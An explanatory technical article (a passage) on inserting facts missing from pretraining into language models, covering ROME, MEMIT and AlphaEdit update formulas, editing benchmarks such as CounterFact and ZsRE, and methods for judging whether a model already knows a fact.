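# Adding facts to language models that were absent from their pretraining data

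## What does it mean for a fact to lie outside a model's pretraining data?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Its first and largest training stage is pretraining, on a vast body of web pages, books and articles. The model learns facts from this text rather than from an explicit list. For example, it learns to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" because sentences in the training text do so. The text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so it doesn't cover later events. Many older facts are also missing, or appear too rarely for the model to have learned them.

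Researchers have worked for several years on ways to add such facts to a trained model. How well these methods work depends a good deal on the kind of fact, and papers that report adding "new knowledge" often use the term for different things.

### How a model holds a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). To test a model, they turn the subject and relation into a question or an unfinished sentence and check whether the model outputs the object.

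Researchers only partly understand where a model stores a fact. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that matter most when the model GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its value from the first run. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7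 points. The feed-forward parts accounted for most of the effect there. Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts work like a lookup table that takes the subject's name and returns stored properties of the subject.

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites work that disputes this picture, arguing that feed-forward neurons show interpretable patterns without storing knowledge in any ordinary sense. Either way, the weights contain no readable index of facts, so a researcher has to run a test to find out whether a given fact is there.

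### Three ways to add a fact

In weight editing, a researcher picks a prompt and the answer it should produce, and an algorithm computes a change to selected weights that makes the model give that answer. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, changes one matrix in one middle layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the change so that it disturbs other stored facts less.

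Fine-tuning continues the gradient-based training used in pretraining, but on a much smaller set of examples, which can be questions with answers or whole documents about the new fact. It may update every weight, or it may freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, as in LoRA. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, name two drawbacks of fine-tuning: it takes a lot of computation, and the model may lose older knowledge.

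Placing the fact in the prompt does not change the model's weights. A person can type the fact in, or a retrieval system can fetch a text that contains it when the model answers. The fact is available as long as it stays in the prompt. Surveys differ on whether this counts as editing. Zhang and colleagues include prompt-based methods in their classification, while Wang and colleagues set retrieval apart because it does not update the knowledge stored in the model.

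### How researchers test an edit

Suppose someone edits a model so that its answer to "Who is the president of the USA?" changes from Trump to Biden, the standard example in Wang and colleagues. Such an edit is usually tested in three ways. The model should give the new answer to that exact question (efficacy or reliability). It should also give the new answer to paraphrases, such as a question about the country's leader or head of government (generalisation or generality). Its answers to unrelated questions, such as who is the prime minister of the UK, should stay the same (specificity or locality).

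The tests are popular largely because they are inexpensive to run. For one benchmark, a question-answering set called ZsRE, Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with one factual statement, one paraphrase and one unrelated statement. GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on the target statements before anyone had edited it. So for some edits that look successful on ZsRE, the model could already give the answer.

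The tests are also shallow, generally covering only the few tokens that follow the prompt. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write whole passages about the subject and a related entity. Scores on the short tests predicted the quality of these passages very weakly. Newer benchmarks such as MQuAKE add multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining the edited fact with others.

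### Replacing an answer and inserting one

Wang and colleagues write an edit as (s, r, o → o\*), where o is the old object and o\* the new one, so the notation presupposes an old object. Zhang and colleagues formally distinguish modification from insertion. Modification takes the model from k, a piece of knowledge it already has, to k′, while insertion takes it from the empty set to k. In modification, the new answer has to override a stored one. There may be nothing to override in insertion, but the model may also know very little about the subject that the new fact could connect to. Success at one is therefore weak evidence of success at the other.

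CounterFact, the best-known editing benchmark, uses false targets, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) explains that such targets came into use because ZsRE had turned out too easy and a model might already know a true target. A model should not have learned a false target in pretraining, so if it gives that answer after an edit, the edit is the likely cause. But the subject is real, and the pretraining text often contains the true answer, so the edit often replaces a fact rather than adding one. *MetaKE* (2026), a paper on a newer editing method, describes CounterFact as a test of replacing an existing fact.

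This is still the common way of testing. *EngramEdit* (October 2026) uses CounterFact, ZsRE and 3,000 counterfactual cases from MQuAKE. Its ZsRE edits use the dataset's reference answers, so an edit can insert a fact, correct one or merely repeat one, depending on the model. Some datasets are aimed at insertion, such as WikiData-recent, which has 1,266 test items and is part of KnowEdit, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues.

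But whether an edit replaces a fact or inserts one depends on what the particular model had already learned. Rosati and colleagues found that only 8% of CounterFact edits to GPT-J, and 18% of those to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, updated a fact that the model already had. By that measure, CounterFact, which was designed to test replacement, mostly tested insertion in these two models. Both are small and old, and a larger model would presumably have more of the facts. Even a model that lacks a fact will usually give some answer, such as naming a city when asked where someone was born, so the edit usually doesn't fill an empty slot. Researchers who want to separate replacement from insertion therefore have to sort the edits for each model first.

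Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* when they needed facts that would be new to a model. They considered making up facts about real subjects, such as that Barack Obama was born in London. They rejected the idea because a model may already store his true birthplace, Honolulu, in which case the made-up fact would update existing knowledge rather than add new knowledge.

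### Four cases

Facts that someone might want to add fall into four broad cases, which differ in what the pretraining text contained.

The most familiar case is an event after the knowledge cutoff. The people and places involved are often well covered in the pretraining data, and only the link between them is new. Many such events also make an old answer out of date. A model whose pretraining data ends in 2023 has no record of Keir Starmer becoming British prime minister, but it does have Rishi Sunak as the answer to who holds the office, so adding the new fact means replacing that answer. The winner of a competition first held after the cutoff has no predecessor, so that fact can be added without replacing an old one.

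An unseen or invented entity is one that the pretraining text never mentions, so the model has little to go on except the pieces of its name. Entities from well-known fiction, such as a famous detective from a novel, are not invented in this sense, because a model has probably seen them in its training text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates them from synthetic names built to be unfamiliar.

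A rare fact appears in the text, but not often, and the threshold for calling it rare is a convention. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, call a fact rare if its subject and object occur together in fewer than 10 documents of PubMed, a large collection of biomedical literature. Type 1 diabetes appears in more than 106,000 PubMed papers, and Evans syndrome, a rare disease, in about 23. About 81% of the triples in their test set (22,952 of 28,375) fall below the threshold. There is no sharp boundary between rare facts and absent ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, work with two biomedical catalogues that give each term an identifying code. About 40% of the terms in one and 54% in the other never appear in the curated annotations of the literature. They use the term "ontology deserts"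 for groups of terms that are catalogued but hardly appear in text.

A contradicted fact conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, like the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The claim may be as absent from the pretraining text as an invented name, but here the text contains a different answer, perhaps thousands of times.

### How researchers decide that a fact is unknown

If the pretraining corpus is public, the most direct method is to search it for the subject and object of a triple and count the matches. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts one occurrence of a fact whenever both entities appear in the same sentence, assuming that the sentence expresses the relation. This produces both false positives and false negatives. For example, a report that Obama gave a speech in Honolulu would count as a mention of his birthplace, but a sentence saying that "he" was born there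 would not.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) showed more clearly how much a string search misses. Text about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "The Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. Gottesman and colleagues labelled about 400 million entity mentions in English Wikipedia, using page links, software that matches names to entities, and software that resolves pronouns and descriptions. Searching these labels beat string search for 66% to 80% of entities. As they retrieved more passages, the share that concerned the entity stayed above 97% with the labels but fell as low as 27% with string search.

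Counts should also come from a corpus similar to the model's pretraining text. PubMed is a reasonable stand-in for a biomedical model, but Yi and colleagues also test general models such as Llama 2, which were trained on a great deal of other text. Counts per sentence are also not comparable with counts per document, so "fewer than 10" can mean different things in different papers.

A cutoff date can identify unseen facts without counting. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and treated questions about events after March 25, 2025 as unseen. Some of those events were scheduled or guessable beforehand, so they made a second set by asking three sizes of the model each question 11 times and dropping every question that any of them got right even once. This reduces contamination but selects for hard questions, as they acknowledge.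 The largest model still picked the right option about 44% of the time when the remaining questions were multiple-choice, so a correct choice among options is poor evidence that a model had the fact. An earlier cutoff puts more facts outside the data, as with a model trained only on text from before 1931.

Invented names are usually safer still. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checked made-up names against The Pile, the public corpus on which the tested models had trained. Depending on the relation, the median real entity occurred 112 to 1,989 times in the main part of the corpus and the median invented one 0 to 2 times, so some of the invented names were already in the corpus. *PhantomBench* (2026) counts a concept as non-existent if it does not occur in a large web corpus, with the stated limitation that the concept may exist outside that corpus or date from after 2023, when the corpus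 ends. Invented subjects also cover only a small part of the problem because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, the subject of a new fact is usually one that the model has already seen.

For most commercial models the corpus is closed, and what remains is to ask the model repeatedly.

### The four grades of Gekhman and colleagues

The most explicit scheme for this is SliCK, which Gekhman and colleagues built for a fine-tuning experiment. It relies on the difference between greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable next token, and sampling, where it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls the randomness, and T = 0 means greedy decoding.

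For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen example questions and answers about the same relation. The model gave one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at T = 0.5 to each prompt, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per fact. P(T = 0) is the share of greedy answers that are correct, and P(T > 0) is the share of sampled answers that are correct. These two numbers determine the fact's grade. The shares in the last column are for PaLM 2-S on EntityQuestions, a set of questions made from Wikidata triples.

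| Grade | Criterion | In words | Example (correct answer) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P(T = 0) = 1 | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P(T = 0) < 1 | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) > 0 | No greedy answer is correct, at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
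| Unknown | P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) = 0 | No answer of either kind is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The last example shows one weakness. Several American towns are named Benedict, so a model could store correct facts about all of them and still never output "Hubbard County". The grading also marked some correct answers wrong, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed to match, 10 were paraphrases or were correct at a coarser or finer level of detail.

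They did check the grades. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so they infer that at most about 3% of the Unknown labels are wrong. The figure was higher with fewer than ten prompts, so the variety of prompts matters. The check suits its purpose, but it again tests the model's outputs. A fact learned in pretraining would still count as unknown if neither sampling nor fine-tuning brought it out.

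### What a run of wrong answers proves

Sampling has an error rate that one can work out. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi credit a model with latent knowledge of a fact if at least one of 50 samples at T = 1 is correct. Take a fact that the model gives 1% of the time. Each sample misses it with probability 0.99, and the draws are independent, so all 50 miss it with probability

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

The test would detect latent knowledge of about 39 of a hundred such facts and miss the other 61, although the model is equally likely to answer each one correctly. With 160 samples, the chance of missing such a fact falls to 20%, and getting it below 5% takes 299. Fifty wrong answers in a row rule out only correct-answer rates above roughly 6%, at 95% confidence.

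Lowering the temperature makes an unlikely answer even less likely to be sampled. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales, so T = 0.5 squares the probabilities first. If a one-token answer has a probability of 1% and the only alternative has 99%, the answer drops to about 0.01%. All 160 samples from the same prompt would then miss it about 98% of the time. Using ten different prompts, as in SliCK, partly offsets this, since one of them may make the answer more likely.

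Drawing more samples helps find facts a model has learned, but it can still miss some. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list and scored every candidate with a simple classifier, trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier may have picked some of these answers by luck, but luck probably doesn't explain the full 9%.

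A small hint can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. The hint gives away part of the answer, so these corrections alone don't show that the models had stored the facts. However, a random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

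Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models a much larger hint, the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model then supplied it in more than half of its graded responses. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Without extra reasoning time, the same models could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts. The recall test was strict, since a model had to pass all four questions about a fact, which differed in wording and direction. Even so, a researcher who had only asked the questions might have classified many of these facts as unknown.

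Whether the training text contained a fact is thus a separate question from whether the model can produce it, and Ye and colleagues recommend recording both. This helps developers decide whether to add documents or improve training on the ones they already have. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes such a check. The developers retrieved web pages useful for answering benchmark questions, confirmed in training experiments that adding the pages raised factual scores, and then looked up whether the original corpus had already contained them.

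Whether a fact counts as "unknown" therefore depends on the prompts, the number of samples and the grading used to test the model. An "unknown" fact may be absent from the pretraining text, or it may have appeared there many times in a form that those prompts did not bring out.

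## How does weight editing write a fact, and what does it assume the model already has?

The formulas behind weight editing are the same whether a fact is missing from a model or merely hard to bring out. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change the second of the two matrices in a feed-forward layer. They take the input vector that represents a subject, work out what the matrix should return for it, and adjust the matrix accordingly. In principle this works for almost any subject, including an invented one, but an unfamiliar name may lack a vector that is clearly its own, and the later layers may have little else stored about the subject.

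### A matrix as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues call W's input vector a key, k, and its output vector a value, v, so v = Wk. They view the layer as a lookup table in which the key represents the subject and the value represents the subject's stored properties.

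Suppose pretraining has stored many such pairs. The keys form the columns of a matrix K, and the values form the columns of V. There are far more pairs than dimensions, so W can't reproduce every pair exactly. Meng and colleagues treat W as the matrix that minimizes the squared error between WK and V.

Unlike a database, a store of this kind returns a value for every key. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Keys to Robust Edits* that the output for a new key k is a weighted sum of the stored values, with weights Kᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹k. A name the model has never seen therefore gets a blend of the values for other names. The result is exact only if W is the best least-squares fit, which is an idealisation of what pretraining produces.

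### ROME in three steps

Suppose someone wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, an example from the ROME paper.

ROME first finds the key, k\*. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the vector entering W, in one chosen middle layer, at the last token of the name. The preceding words affect this vector, so ROME averages it over 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, which the model generates, and uses the average as k\*. The model processes text from left to right, so the key is the same whether the words after the name are about the city, the height or the architect.

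The second step is to find the value. ROME puts a trial vector z in place of the layer's output at that token. Gradient descent then adjusts z, leaving all the weights alone, to minimise

−log P_z(Paris | prompt) + KL(P_z(· | "Space Needle is a") ‖ P(· | "Space Needle is a")).

P is the model's probabilities, and P_z is its probabilities with z in place. The first term, averaged over the random prefixes, falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. v\* is the z that gradient descent finds.

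The third step is to write the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here W′ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The old matrix returns Wk\* for the subject, so the edit has to change that output by v\* − Wk\*. The matrix C = KKᵀ describes which directions the stored keys occupy, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody has the full set of stored keys. Λ is a column vector because its denominator is a single number. Multiplying this column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

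Many other matrices would return v\* for k\*. This one changes the outputs for the stored keys least, in squared error, because C⁻¹ shifts the update towards directions that few of those keys use.

### Why the formula needs no prior knowledge

Multiplying the edited matrix by the key gives

W′k\* = Wk\* + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*.

The old value cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether Wk\* encoded Seattle, a vague guess or nothing. The formula fails only if its denominator, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, is zero. C is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so if it is also invertible, the denominator is positive for every nonzero k\*. ROME can then make the matrix return any chosen value for any nonzero key.

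Yan and colleagues chose to test only edits to facts that the model already stores, but the update itself doesn't require the model to have stored the fact.

The edit guarantees only that one matrix maps one averaged key, k\*, to v\*. For the model to answer "Paris", the key in the actual prompt must also be close to k\*, and the later layers must turn v\* into the word. The search for v\* looks for a vector that the later layers will turn into the word, at least for the prompts it uses, and in ROME's standard tests the edited model gives the target answer to the exact prompt nearly every time. The search requires later layers that can produce the object. This is easy for "Paris" but presumably harder for an invented object, since a single vector would have to make the model produce an unfamiliar string of tokens.

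Two parts of the method behave differently when the subject is unfamiliar. One is the divergence term, which keeps the model's predictions about what the subject is close to what they were before the edit. This makes sense for the Space Needle, but for an invented name those predictions are only guesses. If the model treats an invented river's name as a person's name, the term works against correcting the mistake.

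The other difference should make new facts easier to add. Yan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the value has to change, and the bound grows with the old answer's lead over the new one. A subject with no strong old answer should therefore need a smaller change. This prediction comes from a simplified model in which a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output.

### How a fact spreads to other names

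The edit also changes what the matrix returns for other keys. For any key k, the output moves by the gap v\* − Wk\* multiplied by

s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

This share is 1 for the subject's own key and 0 for a key with no overlap, where C⁻¹ determines how overlap is measured.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let W = 0, so that the matrix stores nothing, and let C be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Suppose an invented town, Tarvelle, has the key k\* = (1, 0). Then C⁻¹k\* = (1, 0), the denominator is 1 and Λ = v\*. The edited matrix returns v\* multiplied by the first coordinate of whatever key it receives:

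| Name | Key | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tarvelle (edited) | (1, 0) | 100% of v\* |
| Tarvella (similar name) | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% of v\* |
| Oskin (dissimilar name) | (0.1, 0.995) | 10% of v\* |

The edit on Tarvelle succeeds completely, even though the matrix started out empty. But Tarvella also gets 80% of the same value. Whether that is enough for the model to give Tarvelle's answer when asked about Tarvella depends on the later layers, whose output isn't proportional to their input.

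Overlap also causes trouble when someone then adds a fact about Tarvella, with its own value u. ROME makes the output for (0.8, 0.6) exactly u, and to do so it adds (u − 0.8v\*) multiplied by the row (0.8, 0.6). The output for Tarvelle becomes

v\* + 0.8(u − 0.8v\*) = 0.36v\* + 0.8u.

When the model reads "Tarvelle", the matrix now returns more of Tarvella's value than of Tarvelle's own. Someone who adds several new entities with similar names could therefore lose earlier facts without editing them directly.

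### What MEMIT changes

ROME was built for one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to write thousands at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main mathematical difference is that ROME imposes the new pair as an equality, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error on the new pairs together with that on the old ones. The change to one layer's matrix is

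Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between the values those keys should have and the values they have now. C₀ is an average over ordinary text, like ROME's C, multiplied by a number λ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the method protects old pairs.

MEMIT therefore doesn't guarantee that the matrix returns the full new value. For a single new fact, the formula closes a fraction q/(1 + q) of the gap, where q = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. In the example above, with C₀ as the identity matrix, q = 1 and the matrix returns only half of v\* for Tarvelle. The fraction is larger when the key points in a direction that is rare in ordinary text. So an unfamiliar name would be easier for MEMIT to write than a familiar one if its key is unusual, but not if its key resembles a blend of common ones.

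The method makes up for partial writing by editing several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It first finds the state that the subject's last token should have at the highest of these layers. Then it edits the layers from lowest to highest, recomputing the keys after each change. With six layers, it aims to close a sixth of the gap to the target state at the lowest layer, a fifth of what remains at the next, and so on, up to everything that remains at the highest.

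### What AlphaEdit changes, and a key it cannot write

In MEMIT, old and new facts compete in one sum of errors. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove this competition by allowing only changes that have no effect on a set of preserved keys. They collect these keys from 100,000 Wikipedia triples in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that the keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. A projection matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along these directions and deletes the rest. For one fact, with no earlier edits to protect, their update simplifies to

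Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀP / (1 + k\*ᵀPk\*).

If k\* is a weighted sum of the preserved keys, and so lies in their span, then Pk\* = 0. The row k\*ᵀP is also zero, so Δ is zero and the matrix doesn't change. A different v\* would not help, because keeping the outputs for the preserved keys fixed also fixes the output for any weighted sum of them.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, if (1, 0) is the only preserved key, P keeps only the second coordinate. AlphaEdit then cannot write a fact for a new subject whose key is also (1, 0). It closes about 26% of the gap for a subject with the key (0.8, 0.6), and about 50% for one with the key (0.1, 0.995). If (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are both preserved, they span the whole plane, so AlphaEdit cannot write any fact.

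AlphaEdit has room to write in real layers partly because its protection is approximate. K₀ has 100,000 columns and the keys have far fewer dimensions, so the preserved keys could easily span the entire space if every nonzero eigenvalue counted. AlphaEdit treats weakly used directions, those with eigenvalues below 0.01, as free, so an edit can slightly change the preserved outputs.

Here, too, the method depends on how much of the subject's key lies outside the directions that ordinary subjects use, not on whether the model knows the subject. The algebra doesn't determine whether that share is larger or smaller for unfamiliar names.

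### Does an unfamiliar name have its own key?

The spread between names would be harmless if every name's key were at right angles to all the others, and for typical pairs this is nearly true. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) measured keys in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The average cosine similarity between the keys of different subjects was about 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. The similarity between keys for the same subject across statements, questions and instructions was 0.88 to 0.92.

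Yan and colleagues found that keys identify subjects much less reliably in Llama 2. They measured kᵀC⁻¹k\*, the overlap term in ROME's formula. When they rephrased the subject's name, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", the normalised overlap generally fell from 1 to below 0.4. They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text and found many unrelated passages with keys close to those of edited subjects. One of the closest matches for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe".

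The two sets of results are compatible, partly because Liu and colleagues changed only the sentence around the name, while Yan and colleagues changed the name itself. An average over pairs of subjects is also a poor guide to the closest pairs. The measures also differ, because C⁻¹ magnifies differences along directions that stored keys rarely use. Liu and colleagues found that changing the form of the prompt moved the edited layer's output by 26.1 units on average with C in the formula and 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place.

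Neither study separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) come closer in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They took the model's internal state at the last token of a name and fed it back to the model with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out a name. If the state contains the whole name, the model should be able to reproduce it. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so the ability is largely specific to names.

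Success at recovering a full name from the state at its last token depended mainly on how often the name occurred in The Pile, on which some of the tested models had trained, and less on how many tokens the name had. That state was enough for frequent names but generally not for rarer ones. When the model also had access to the original text, the best model's success rose from 64% to 93%, so it could still retrieve the rest of the name from the earlier tokens.

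ROME computes its key from the model's state at the last token of the subject's name. If that state contains only part of a rare name, two rare names with the same ending may have similar keys, and a fact written for one may spread to the other. This is an inference from Morand and colleagues' measurements of how well a name can be recovered from the state. The states for two names could still differ even if neither state contains the full name. Comparing the keys of many unfamiliar names would test directly whether they are similar.

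There is also evidence that models separate entities imperfectly in general. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models' internal states group mentions of the same entity together and keep different entities apart. The models' scores, on measures analogous to precision and recall, ranged from 0.66 to 0.9.

### Several facts about one new subject

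A new entity usually comes with several facts, such as a new company's founder, headquarters and product. These facts all have the same key, because the key contains only the subject, and a matrix can return only one value for one key. If someone uses ROME to write the founder and then the headquarters, the second edit fixes the output at the second value, and the search for that value has no explicit requirement to keep the founder.

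*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to write pairs of facts into GPT-J. When both facts were about the same subject, the similarity of their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) found more generally that fewer edits succeeded as the keys in a batch got closer together.

*MEMIT-Merge* solves the conflict by searching for a single value that produces all the answers about a subject. This works for the original wording but leaves little margin for error. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the value and measured how much made the model's answers unreliable. The limit was about 92.9 units for a single fact and 23.3 for several facts about one subject. The change of 26.1 units caused by rewording the prompt is well below the first limit but slightly above the second.

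This problem also affects known subjects, but it matters more for new ones. An editor may need to write only one fact to update a company's chief executive, but to introduce a company that was absent from the pretraining data, it has to fit everything worth knowing about the company into the value for one key.

### What later layers can add

The model also stores other attributes of a familiar subject. When it reads "Space Needle", its layers retrieve the facts that this is a tower and a tourist attraction, which can help it use a new fact. Morand and colleagues trained a simple linear map on only 50 examples to convert the model's internal state for a landmark's name into its state for the landmark's country. The map gave the exact country for 74% of test landmarks. They used only landmarks whose country the model already knew, so the result applies to familiar names.

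In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when such associations are missing. They put 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's predictions only a little, they classed the answer as unassociated, meaning the model had hardly relied on anything stored about that person.

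Llama 3 gave 7,381 unassociated wrong answers, which made up 94% of its answers about the least popular group of people and 34% of its answers about the most popular group. In these cases, the internal state vectors at the name were about 95% as long in the middle layers as those for correct answers. The vectors entering W, the matrix that ROME edits, were less aligned with the directions to which W responds most strongly. Less information passed from the name to the end of the prompt, and the model spread its probability over more possible answers.

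The difference in information flow partly results from the method, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the answers by that flow. The differences in length and alignment are independent evidence that unfamiliar subjects bring up less stored knowledge, although the 5% reduction is small. They don't show that an edit will fail, because ROME's formula adjusts for a short or badly aligned key, and ROME searches for a v\* that the later layers do pick up.

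*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) suggests that later layers can use an attribute even when the model has almost no other information about the subject. In one experiment, GPT-J had to choose a person's occupation from 28 options, given only a first name, such as Anita. It was right 5% of the time, close to chance. The experimenters then computed a vector from a sentence of the person's biography and added it to the model's internal state at the name. Accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 55% when the sentence was in the prompt instead.

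So an attribute can take effect even when the model has no other facts stored about the person. But the experiment changed the model's internal state during a single run, not its weights. "Anita" is also a familiar name, even if this Anita is unknown, and the model already had a lot of information about the occupations. An invented surname that splits into unusual tokens would be a harder test.

A model may also represent internally that a name is unfamiliar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) sorted players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown by asking a model for their attributes, and identified internal features that are active for one group or the other. The features for unknown entities also respond to invented names such as the "Glibberthorn plant". ROME's search optimizes for the target answer and for unchanged predictions after "is a", but not for removing this signal. An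 edited model could therefore give the right answer about an invented plant while its internal state still marks the plant as unknown.

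## Do weight edits fail more often on rare or unfamiliar facts?

Experimental results are mixed on whether unfamiliar facts are harder to write into a model, and the question can't be settled from the formulas for weight editing. ROME nearly always makes a model repeat a rare fact when the prompt uses the original wording. When the wording changes, one study finds slightly more failures for rare facts than for common ones, and another finds the opposite. Rare facts also tend to come with other difficulties, such as questions with several right answers.

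### Entities that appeared after pretraining

In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models the definition of an entity that was missing from their pretraining data, then tested them on other sentences about it. The simpler of their two main datasets, Entity Inferences, has 170 test sentences about 85 TV shows, natural disasters and invented people. The model must choose the best word for a blank from about ten options. For example, if the definition describes the series *Dracula* as a horror drama, the model should choose "scared" over "athletic" to complete "Dracula makes me feel".

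GPT-2 XL chose correctly 32.9% of the time before any edit. ROME raised this to 54.3%, fine-tuning all the weights to 62.9%, and placing the definition in the prompt to 64.1%. Using a randomly chosen definition of something else in the prompt lowered accuracy to 26.5%, so the prompt's gain came from the content of the definition, not the extra text. ROME achieved more than two thirds of that gain. It also did less damage than fine-tuning, as accuracy on sentences about similar entities fell to 29.9% after ROME and to 24.1% after fine-tuning.

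The harder dataset, ECBD, has 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about 208 entities that originated between January 2020 and September 2021. The model has to fill in a missing phrase in each sentence, and the entity's definition rarely contains that phrase. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the phrase better. GPT-2 XL's perplexity was 42.8 before editing, 39.4 after fine-tuning and 26.6 with the definition in the prompt. ROME raised it above 100. Onoe and colleagues left this result out of their main comparison because ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object, and general definitions don't fit that format well.

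The subject format probably explains part of ROME's shortfall. Onoe and colleagues gave ROME a one-word subject, such as "Hurricane" for Hurricane Nana or "Tale" for the series *Tale of the Nine Tailed*. The key for "Hurricane" contains nothing about Nana because that word comes later in the sentence. Such an edit stores the new fact under a common word, so its result is weak evidence of how well ROME handles an unfamiliar name.

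Onoe and colleagues used ROME to add a fact about which company a business executive runs, then had the model continue a text about that person. With a familiar person and an unfamiliar company (Steve Jobs and "State Powers"), the text was about electric cars and energy, which fits the company's name. With an unfamiliar person and a familiar company (Lawrence Palmer and Apple), the text said Palmer designed Macintosh computers. When both were unfamiliar, the text described the person, again Palmer, as an actor in a television series. This suggests that ROME works only when at least one of the two entities in the fact is familiar to the model, but there is only one example of each kind.

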